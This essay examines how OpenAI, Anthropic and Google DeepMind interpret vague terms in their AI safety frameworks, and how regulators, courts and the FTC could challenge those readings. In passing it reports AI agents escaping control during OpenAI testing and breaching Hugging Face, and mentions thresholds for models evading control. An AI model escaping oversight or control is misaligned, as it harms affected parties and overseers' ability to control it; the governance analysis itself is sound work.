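A day later OpenAI added a note to its launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025). In it, the company called the launch a "limited release", rated the model a Medium risk, and promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", who pay much less than Pro users. Zvi Mowshowitz asked the company about this and reported the rule more fully in *We’re in Deep Research*. OpenAI considered itself obliged to share safety information once a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers building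 on its models through its API, but not while only Pro users had access.

Mowshowitz disagreed with drawing the line here because anyone with $200 could use the tool, and considered the launch strongly against the spirit of the 2023 and 2024 commitments. The 2023 text supports that view, as it covers "public releases" and makes no exception for expensive ones. OpenAI could reply that "significant" allows some discretion, and that a launch capped at 100 queries per user a month is not very significant.

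On February 5, OpenAI expanded access to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Two days later, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) promised the system card "before we expand access". The promise makes sense only if "expand" meant adding a cheaper plan rather than more countries.

OpenAI published its *Deep research System Card* (2025) on February 25, the day Plus users got the tool. In it, the company wrote that it had rigorously tested the model before the Pro launch and had since done more testing of selected risks. Starting with a small group is a sensible way to release a new tool, but it meant that for three weeks paying customers were using the model while outsiders could not examine the tests behind it. Still, OpenAI disclosed the main part of its interpretation within a day, so people could argue about it almost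 from the start.

### "Not a frontier model"

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers through its API. Under the rule Mowshowitz had reported in February, an API release called for a system card. OpenAI published none. This time it said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

When a reporter asked OpenAI for the policy behind this, the company cited the 2023 clause on the "current industry frontier" and a passage in its new Preparedness Framework, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The passage focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't cover.

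Whether the 2023 clause exempts GPT-4.1 depends on what "current" means. If it means current at the time of each release, OpenAI was right, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public and probably more capable. But the clause lists the current models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were the leading models in July 2023. If "current" refers to that date, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly covered, because OpenAI promoted it as better than GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4.

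Both readings have awkward results. If the frontier were fixed at its 2023 level, nearly every model a large company released would eventually be covered. If the frontier moves, only a model that surpasses all earlier ones is covered, so a company that always came a close second would never have to report. The texts companies and governments have used since then differ on this point too.

| Text | What counts as a frontier model or as within scope | Does a company's second-best model count? |
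|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful than the current industry frontier | Not if "current" means the day of release |
| White House, September 2023 | More powerful than the company's own current best model | Not if "current" means the day of release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Matches or exceeds the abilities found in the most advanced models | Usually not |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Yes, if its training used enough computing power |

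The second row comes from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a later version of the promises.

OpenAI's past practice counts somewhat against its reading. CyberScoop noted that the company had published safety reports with earlier fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing. He thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from one.

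A model can also behave worse than its predecessor without being at the frontier. The security firm SplxAI gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o the same instructions for a financial advice chatbot and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and these failures are far less serious than a catastrophe, but customers would have expected to find such a result in a system card.

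This was the least secret of the three readings. OpenAI had kept the 2023 clause on its website, and it told reporters that week why there would be no card. But an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the February rule, which didn't mention whether a model was at the frontier.

### Models that never leave the company

A duty that begins with release doesn't cover a model that only the company's own staff use. Some safety frameworks partly fill this gap by treating internal use as a kind of deployment. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about this requirement. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its pre-launch safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

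"Large-scale" is also open to interpretation. A model can do damage during testing, as the Hugging Face breach showed. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so a duty tied to public release would not have covered it.

### What the law now counts as deployment

SB 53 addresses much of the 2025 trouble. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, "before, or concurrently with, deploying" it. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it gives a third party access to it, whether to use, change or copy the model or to build it into other software. The act exempts access provided primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

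If the act had applied in 2025 and the models were above its computing threshold, OpenAI would have needed a report on deep research on February 2, because Pro subscribers are third parties whatever they pay. Google would have needed one on March 25 unless the exemption covered it. Doshi explained that Google wanted feedback to improve the model, which sounds a little like evaluation. That argument would probably fail with hundreds of millions of users, but a company that offered a "research preview" to a few thousand people would have a better chance.

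GPT-4.1 is harder to classify. The act's threshold of 10^26 operations covers both the original training and later fine-tuning, and it doesn't depend on how a model ranks against its rivals, which avoids the argument about "current". But OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't calculate whether the model reaches the threshold. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because as training methods improve, a company can build a very capable model that stays below the threshold. The act also doesn't define "substantially modified", so it's debatable whether a fine-tuned version needs its own report.

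The European Union's code of practice uses the AI Act's trigger, which is placing a model on the market. A company does this when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not it charges. Calling a free release experimental would therefore do little to avoid the trigger. Only the EU market counts, so deep research would have met the trigger on February 5, when European Pro users got access, rather than at the American launch three days earlier. Under the code, a signatory sends its report on a model to the EU's AI Office rather than straight to the public.

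Neither law treats purely internal use as the same as release. According to a preamble to the EU's AI Act, a model isn't on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes a company's research code might fit that description, but the company could hardly claim this if its products depended on the work.

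California's law explicitly separates deploying a model from using it internally. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The act doesn't define "extensively". Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators considered making these assessments public, but late amendments to the bill removed them from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). A company could therefore use a model internally for a year and send the state four summaries, without having to publish a report on that model until it let someone else use it.

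## Who decides what a framework means inside an AI company?

A company's interpreting authority is the person or office that decides what words like "significantly" or "extensively" mean in its framework, and whose reading colleagues follow. Anthropic gives this job to one officer. At OpenAI, a committee advises and the chief executive decides. Google DeepMind's current framework doesn't name anyone.

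### Anthropic's officer

Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy describes only as "a designated member of staff". The role has existed since the first version of the policy, according to GovAI. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, took over from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish around the time of the October 2024 revision, AI Productivity reported. The policy doesn't name the current officer or specify who appoints them.

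Interpreting the policy is the last of the officer's six listed duties. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, and receives reports that someone has broken it. One person can therefore propose a rule, decide what it means, approve a release under it, and receive a report that the release violated it.

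The policy has some protection against this. Employees can take a complaint to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and the recipients of a complaint about the officer's own conduct must include a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all these complaints, including those Anthropic could not substantiate.

The officer and the chief executive share power over Risk Reports. Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The two executives then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They do not have to send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have approved it. The policy gives those two bodies no vote unless a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, although a board can normally overrule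 its executives.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. Many small interpretations of its safety commitments might begin there. For example, an engineer could ask whether a planned shortcut in testing is allowed, get an answer and act on it. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to document formal reports and what it found, but it doesn't mention these inquiries.

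Anthropic must hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer had approved a report without asking whether the officer's reading of "significantly" made sense.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms. The same person appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The Preparedness Framework doesn't list the members.

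At OpenAI, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them.

The framework expressly tells the group to make "the final determination" on one question, whether the framework covers a model at all. This would include cases like GPT-4.1, where the question was whether a model had a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. But OpenAI doesn't explain how this power fits with leadership's right to make all final decisions.

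No one is assigned to decide other questions of meaning. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told a reporter that the group had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That finding about the model left open a question about the text, which was whether the clause on misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy at all. The group oversees "adherence" to the framework, so it would be the natural body to answer, but the framework does not expressly give it that task.

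The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is reasonable advice for choosing between two equally good safeguards, but less suitable for deciding what a clause requires, because a group that wants to avoid disruption has a reason to prefer the narrower reading. OLC's guidelines, by contrast, put the best reading of the law first.

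OpenAI's lawyers have a larger role in the separate framework the company wrote for the Californian and European rules. The legal department oversees changes to that document and decides which are necessary. Material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees compliance in Europe. OpenAI then has up to 30 days to publish the change and its justification, whereas Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

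This arrangement could produce two readings of the same words. OpenAI's two frameworks define dangerous cyber capability almost identically. Neither framework establishes whose reading would prevail if the lawyers read a definition one way for the state and the Safety Advisory Group read it another way for a release.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed "function"

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company may generally release a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For thresholds that concern automated research or a model evading control, this also applies to high-risk uses inside Google. The three-sentence section on governance says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't identify any person or body.

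In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI objected to this but otherwise considered the new version an improvement. Readers cannot tell from the section who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google DeepMind used to be more specific. In February 2025 it named three bodies that might approve its plan for a model nearing a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) But the company introduced the list with "such as" and joined the names with "and/or", so even then the public could not tell which council made the final decision.

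In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) used some newer names. It said that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements the forum. The forum is probably all or part of the framework's "governance function", but an outsider who wanted to dispute what "acceptable" means still would not know whom to address.

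Companies could fix this kind of vagueness fairly easily, because they know who will decide whether help to a novice is "significant", though they may not know how much help that is. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, and the median for risk governance was 20 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 75 percent, the widest such gap in any of the study's four areas. One explanation the researchers offer is that governance can borrow from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still developing.

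### The companies and OLC, point by point

OLC is the closest government equivalent because the rest of the executive branch follows its readings of the law. The table compares its normal practice with what the companies have disclosed.

| | OLC | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the interpreter | The president, with Senate confirmation | Not disclosed | The chief executive or a delegate | Not disclosed |
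| Other duties | Mainly legal advice | Approves releases, proposes amendments, receives complaints | Members are leaders from across the company | Not disclosed |
| Binding force | Binds agencies by custom, but the president can overrule it | The officer makes the call; who can overrule it is not disclosed | Advisory, except on whether the framework covers a model | Approval required before release |
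| Written reasons | Yes, in formal opinions | For conclusions about risk, but not for each reading | Yes, for the group's decisions | Safety case at the main thresholds; reasons for approval not disclosed |
| Precedent | Does not lightly depart from earlier opinions | Not disclosed | Can reuse earlier safeguards reports | Can rely on an earlier assessment |
| Dissent | Second deputy and other agencies comment on drafts | Internal criticism reaches the board and Trust | Chair makes final decisions; staff can raise concerns | Not disclosed |
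| Publication | Presumed for significant opinions, with exceptions such as classification | Redacted Risk Reports; readings only by choice | Reasons for major deployments, sometimes redacted | Test results and safeguards; approval decisions not disclosed |
| Protection for those who rely on a reading | A strong defense against prosecution | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OLC's appointment process often gives it less independence than it appears to. Senate confirmation lets people outside the executive branch question a nominee, and none of the companies describes an equivalent. But Steven Bradbury, David Barron and Caroline Krass all ran the office as acting heads without being confirmed to that post. A president can also dismiss the head of OLC at any time, so a one-year term at OpenAI does not obviously offer weaker protection.

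None of the companies has a stated rule about following its earlier readings, but two of them have something a little like precedent. OpenAI's framework applies to a new deployment only if an existing safeguards report doesn't already deal with the risk. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model only if the model has improved enough that the earlier reasons for accepting its risks might no longer hold. In both cases, an old decision governs new models until someone notices an important difference. This avoids much repeated work, but if the original decision relied on a generous reading, that reading carries over to later models without anyone examining it again.

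The last row probably matters most for how people behave. Officials have reason to want a written OLC opinion, even one with strained reasoning, because it protects them from prosecution. None of the three frameworks gives employees similar protection for following the company's interpretation. Anthropic's promise of protection from retaliation covers people who report violations, not people who relied on an interpretation. Company staff therefore have less to gain from asking for a dubious interpretation and less reason to ask for it in writing, so a company may leave fewer records of its generous readings than the government did.

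### One doubtful case under two procedures

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace one of a "small number" of top specialists, for example "hundreds". Suppose a new model can do the work of a certain kind of specialist, and there are 1,500 of them in the world. If 1,500 counts as a small number, Anthropic plans to extend its weapons protections to more uses, which may hinder some legitimate scientists. If it doesn't, Anthropic can release the model with its existing protections.

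At Anthropic, the officer decides this. Risk Reports come out only every three to six months, so the release may well fall between two of them. In that case, the officer must approve the release, and if the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks. The policy does not require anyone else to check the officer's reading of "small number" beforehand, although the chief executive would presumably hear about a decision this important.

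Other readers become involved with the next Risk Report, which may come months after the release. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the chief executive and the officer must both approve it. The board and the Trust receive the approved version, and at least 200 employees can read it without redactions. The Trust can also ask for an outside review, public or private. This doubt would not itself require Anthropic to commission one, because that duty depends on the threshold for automated research.

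These readers are reviewing a long risk report and can object to the interpretation only if they notice it. A sentence saying the model "does not replace a small number of specialists" would hide the figure of 1,500. The 50 percent dividing line in the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was also hidden until METR described it.

Suppose the same words were in a statute and a federal agency asked OLC whether 1,500 was a small number. Under OLC's guidelines, the agency would send its own legal analysis with the question. OLC would usually consult other agencies with a stake in the answer, and one of them might argue that 1,500 experts is very few in a world of eight billion people. A lawyer would draft an opinion, and a second deputy would review its reading of "small" before OLC issued it and before anyone acted on it. The opinion would have to explain why 1,500 was or wasn't small, and OLC would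 feel some obligation to apply the same reasoning to a later case with 1,200.

That procedure is clearly better for catching a bad reading early, provided that people follow it. The White House prevented this for Stellar Wind by keeping other lawyers out. Anthropic can also limit who reads its Risk Report. In July 2026 it stopped giving the fully unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and set the minimum number of readers at 200, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. But Anthropic had to publish that change, whereas the president restricted access to Stellar Wind in secret.

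### Closer to the money, with more people watching

A company's interpreter probably has a stronger personal interest in the outcome than an OLC lawyer does. An officer who is also a co-founder presumably owns a substantial share of the company, and a strict reading can delay a product while competitors release theirs. OLC's lawyers earn the same salary whatever they decide, but they face pressure from loyalty to the president who chose them and from warnings that people will die if they refuse. Either kind of pressure can bias a judgment. The officer also has to approve releases under the rules they interpret, whereas OLC could advise the president that surveillance was lawful but did not run the NSA.

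A company's interpreter is likely to understand the facts better than a government lawyer secretly interpreting surveillance law. Secrecy kept the NSA's own lawyers from correcting John Yoo's factual errors. A Responsible Scaling Officer works in the same company as the people who run the tests and can ask them what a score means. The officer is therefore more likely to make errors of judgment, such as accepting a convenient meaning of "small number", than errors about what the model did.

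Anthropic's readings also have a larger potential audience than OLC's secret ones. Only a handful of Justice Department officials knew about Stellar Wind at first, while at least 200 Anthropic employees must see the full Risk Report. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Some of those employees own stock, and they presumably still have to protect trade secrets. But they don't risk prison for describing a bad interpretation, as an official who leaked a classified OLC opinion might.

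Anthropic has also given some outside reviewers a fairly strong position. The organizations it formally chooses to review its Risk Reports cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report with only the redactions the law requires, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Evaluators who work inside the companies may see even more.

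This case for company oversight is much weaker at the other two companies. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the group decides whether to seek an independent opinion. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". Neither framework requires the company to show its full reasoning to a fixed number of people who had no part in the decision.

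Having more readers also doesn't give any of them the power to refuse. OLC's second readers could not overrule President Bush in 2004, and he changed Stellar Wind only when senior officials prepared to resign. Anthropic's trustees, employees and reviewers are mostly in the same position. They can object, publish what they can, or leave. In the disputes so far over the two companies' frameworks, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that its board or a committee overturned an interpretation of its framework, though that could have happened privately.

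## Can a regulator or court reject a developer's reading?

A judge or regulator, unlike employees and outside reviewers, can overrule a developer's reading of its framework if a law gives them something to enforce.

California makes voluntary promises enforceable by ordering companies to follow whatever they publish. The European Union instead wrote its own duties, and its regulator judges whether a company's documents and conduct meet them. Under older laws against deception, a company that was free to promise nothing can still be liable for misleading people about what it does.

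### What California made binding

SB 53 places its main duties on frontier model developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

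The company still chooses its own thresholds. It must describe how it defines and assesses them, but the act sets no minimum level of precision. A court could therefore reject a company's reading of "significantly" but could not replace the word with a stricter one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still faces.

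A large developer also must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it complies with its framework. The act excuses such a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone would not excuse a strained reading.

This exception covers only what a company says. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, releases its smaller model without the biology filter and reports that it followed its framework. The attorney general sues, and a judge decides that raising novices' success from 30 in 100 to 40 was significant help after all. Larkfield's report was false, but the company avoids a penalty for it if its officers honestly held a reasonable view. Larkfield could still face a penalty for the release, because the act penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework"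 and makes no exception for honest mistakes. Good faith might reduce that penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

The act doesn't require the judge to give weight to Larkfield's reading of its own framework. The legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally, but that instruction doesn't extend to documents companies write under it. A judge might borrow from California contract law, which resolves any remaining uncertainty against whoever caused it, and vague wording would then be a risk for the company that wrote it. Larkfield could reply that a framework is not a contract and that the state should not fine anyone without fair warning of what a rule requires. The fair-warning argument is weaker than usual because Larkfield wrote the rule.

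Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. Late amendments cut the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. As of July 2025, the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to the California State Assembly. The enacted version has no such requirement, so the state has no outsider routinely checking whether companies follow their protocols.

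### Is a new reading a "material modification"?

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The act doesn't define the phrase. If the phrase covers reinterpretation, the developer must disclose a new reading of unchanged text about as quickly as an amendment.

Larkfield could argue that the phrase does not cover reinterpretation. Its memo on "significantly" did not change the framework's wording, and the act requires the company to publish "the modified frontier AI framework", which implies that the document has changed. Posting an identical text would inform nobody. Staff also interpret a framework whenever they apply it to a new model, and a company could hardly publish and justify every such interpretation.

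The attorney general could answer that the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A memo that tells staff what score counts as significant is a documented protocol for assessing risk. Replacing it with a looser memo would therefore modify the framework, even if the company's web page stayed the same. The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", and a company could defeat that purpose by publishing a vague rule and keeping the real one in a memo.

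This argument works best if the company had written down one standard and then replaced it. A first interpretation of an open question doesn't modify anything. The argument also implies, awkwardly, that if internal memos belong to the framework, the company should have published the earlier ones too. Since the definition covers only "documented" protocols, an officer who decided each case without writing anything down would have nothing to disclose. A court would probably not treat ordinary clarifications as modifications, but the state would have a fair chance of winning if a written change allowed models the company used to stop.

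The state could also win without settling whether Larkfield modified its framework. If 40 in 100 is significant help in the ordinary sense, Larkfield broke the framework either way. But a claim of noncompliance depends on somebody discovering the reading, whereas the 30-day rule would provide early notice of it.

### What California can find out

Companies may redact parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years, so the state could ask for the missing text later. The five-year rule doesn't cover a memo that was never part of a published document.

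SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a new power to inspect a company's files, so he relies on his office's general investigative powers. Rob Bonta used them on September 30, 2026, when he subpoenaed OpenAI about the July breach of Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Investigators can learn a lot that a company hasn't made public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state later alleged OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

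Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the act and report it to the attorney general. These staff are the most likely to have read a memo on what "significantly" means.

Outsiders can sometimes build a case from published documents alone. In September the Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, accused the company of at least three later breaches. Forlini (2026) explained the argument in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to assessing each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and giving it a risk tier in each. It then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing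 any tiers.

OpenAI said that it was confident of its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It could argue that it had reported the same assessments under other names. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where the two frameworks' levels nearly match, but not for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project the Preparedness Framework contains no such assessment. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize, in a report with each new model, the assessments it makes under its framework and their results. The complaint therefore looks stronger than the one in February, which depended on a disputed condition in a single clause. OpenAI may have made the loss-of-control assessments privately, in which case it may have followed its framework but failed to report the results.

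### New York's power to write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws use a $500 million revenue threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

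For interpretation, New York's law differs from California's mainly in giving rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this power. California gave no agency a general power to make rules. Depending on how far its authority extends, the New York office might define a material modification to include new readings, or require companies to explain how they apply words like "significantly". A company that disagreed would then be disputing a published regulation instead of choosing between two readings of a vague statute.

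The office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Before the act took effect, the legislature cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

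### Europe's regulator reads for purpose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that these models could cause across the EU. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means.

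A company cannot satisfy the AI Act just by following its own framework, though that might be enough in California. If a company set a very high threshold and stayed below it, the Commission could still find that the company had not reduced the risk enough. The developer's reading of its own document therefore matters less, although the Commission also has to interpret terms that can be read broadly or narrowly, including "systemic risk".

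In the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The code calls "purposive interpretation" particularly important because AI develops so fast. A signatory would therefore struggle to defend a reading that follows a commitment's wording but leaves a serious danger unaddressed.

Reading a rule for its purpose does not always produce the stricter result. A company can argue that a safeguard serves no purpose for a particular model, which is roughly how one would defend OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause. Under the AI Act, however, the company has to persuade a regulator that can check the facts.

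The Commission can request documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Signatories to the code must give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework and must report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe what would undermine it. A signatory could hardly do this without revealing how it interprets some of its commitments. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that this information goes to regulators, not the public. European officials may therefore learn of a reading that the public cannot debate.

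| Law | Who can bring a case | What they can demand or receive | Limit on fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Documents, by subpoena under general powers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Financial Services office and attorney general | Incident reports, and possibly more under future rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, full frameworks, model reports and access to the model | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
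| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Usually no fine for a first violation |

A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of up to €600 million. It could ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine, so the Commission's reading isn't final either.

### What the audience understood

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for making a deceptive promise, even if no law required the promise. It used this power on privacy policies in the 1990s, when most American websites had no legal duty to publish one. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, a popular web-hosting company, of misrepresenting how it used the personal information it collected, and GeoCities settled.

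Deception law gives a developer's private reading very little weight. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if it meant the other. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

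The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Most people who use a chatbot have never read a safety framework, and few would choose a chatbot based on how its developer defines a weapons threshold. But a bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its systems might well care about the developer's promises on monitoring. The FTC would therefore have an easier case over a prominent safety claim than over a technical clause.

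On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. The usual way to prove deception is to compare what a company advertised with what it did, and the documents on safeguards could include internal readings of a safety commitment. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not the scrutiny is disproportionate, an agency with broad discretion can challenge one company's readings and ignore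 another's.

States have similar laws. In August a group of attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company may have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes. California sued on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that, while OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards.

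SB 53 may have been a poor fit because it requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach physically harmed nobody. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers the gap a mistake. The older law could also be more expensive for OpenAI. It allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and California courts have sometimes counted violations by how many people a misleading statement reached. A misleading statement that reached a million people could in theory cost $2.5 billion.

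### What a company tells investors

Investors can sue without waiting for a regulator. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can recover losses caused by a material false or misleading statement in the registration document. They usually don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its research threshold appears in a registration document.

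A determination is partly an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a developer that told investors its staff saw no sign of a threshold might be liable for misleading them if it left out that the staff had counted any chance below 50 percent as a "no".

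Vague terms give companies some protection from investor lawsuits. Courts often dismiss claims about statements too general for investors to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over a chief executive who had broken the ethics code he promoted. The court regarded the code as aspirational. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk may be equally hard to sue over. Investors also have to show a financial loss, so they have no claim over a dangerous reading that never affects the share price.

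### When authors interpret their own rules

American courts have long argued over a similar question, how far to trust a government agency's reading of its own rules. In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock* (1945) and *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's interpretation of its own regulation unless it was plainly wrong. The reasoning was that the agency knows what it meant and understands the subject.

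John Manning, a law professor, objected in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1996 that deferring to an agency's reading of its own regulation rewards vague drafting. The agency can write the regulation loosely and settle its meaning later, without the public notice that a new regulation requires. Manning wanted judges to interpret regulations themselves and give an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

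In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine but did not end it. A Vietnam veteran and the government disagreed over the word "relevant" in a rule on disability claims. Judges must now exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation before they call a rule ambiguous. Even then, they defer only to a reasonable reading that is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. They do not defer to a reading adopted for convenience in a lawsuit or one that unfairly surprises people who relied on an earlier view. Justice Elena Kagan also rejected Manning's point about incentives, writing that there was "scarcely an anecdote" of an agency drafting vaguely to gain power.

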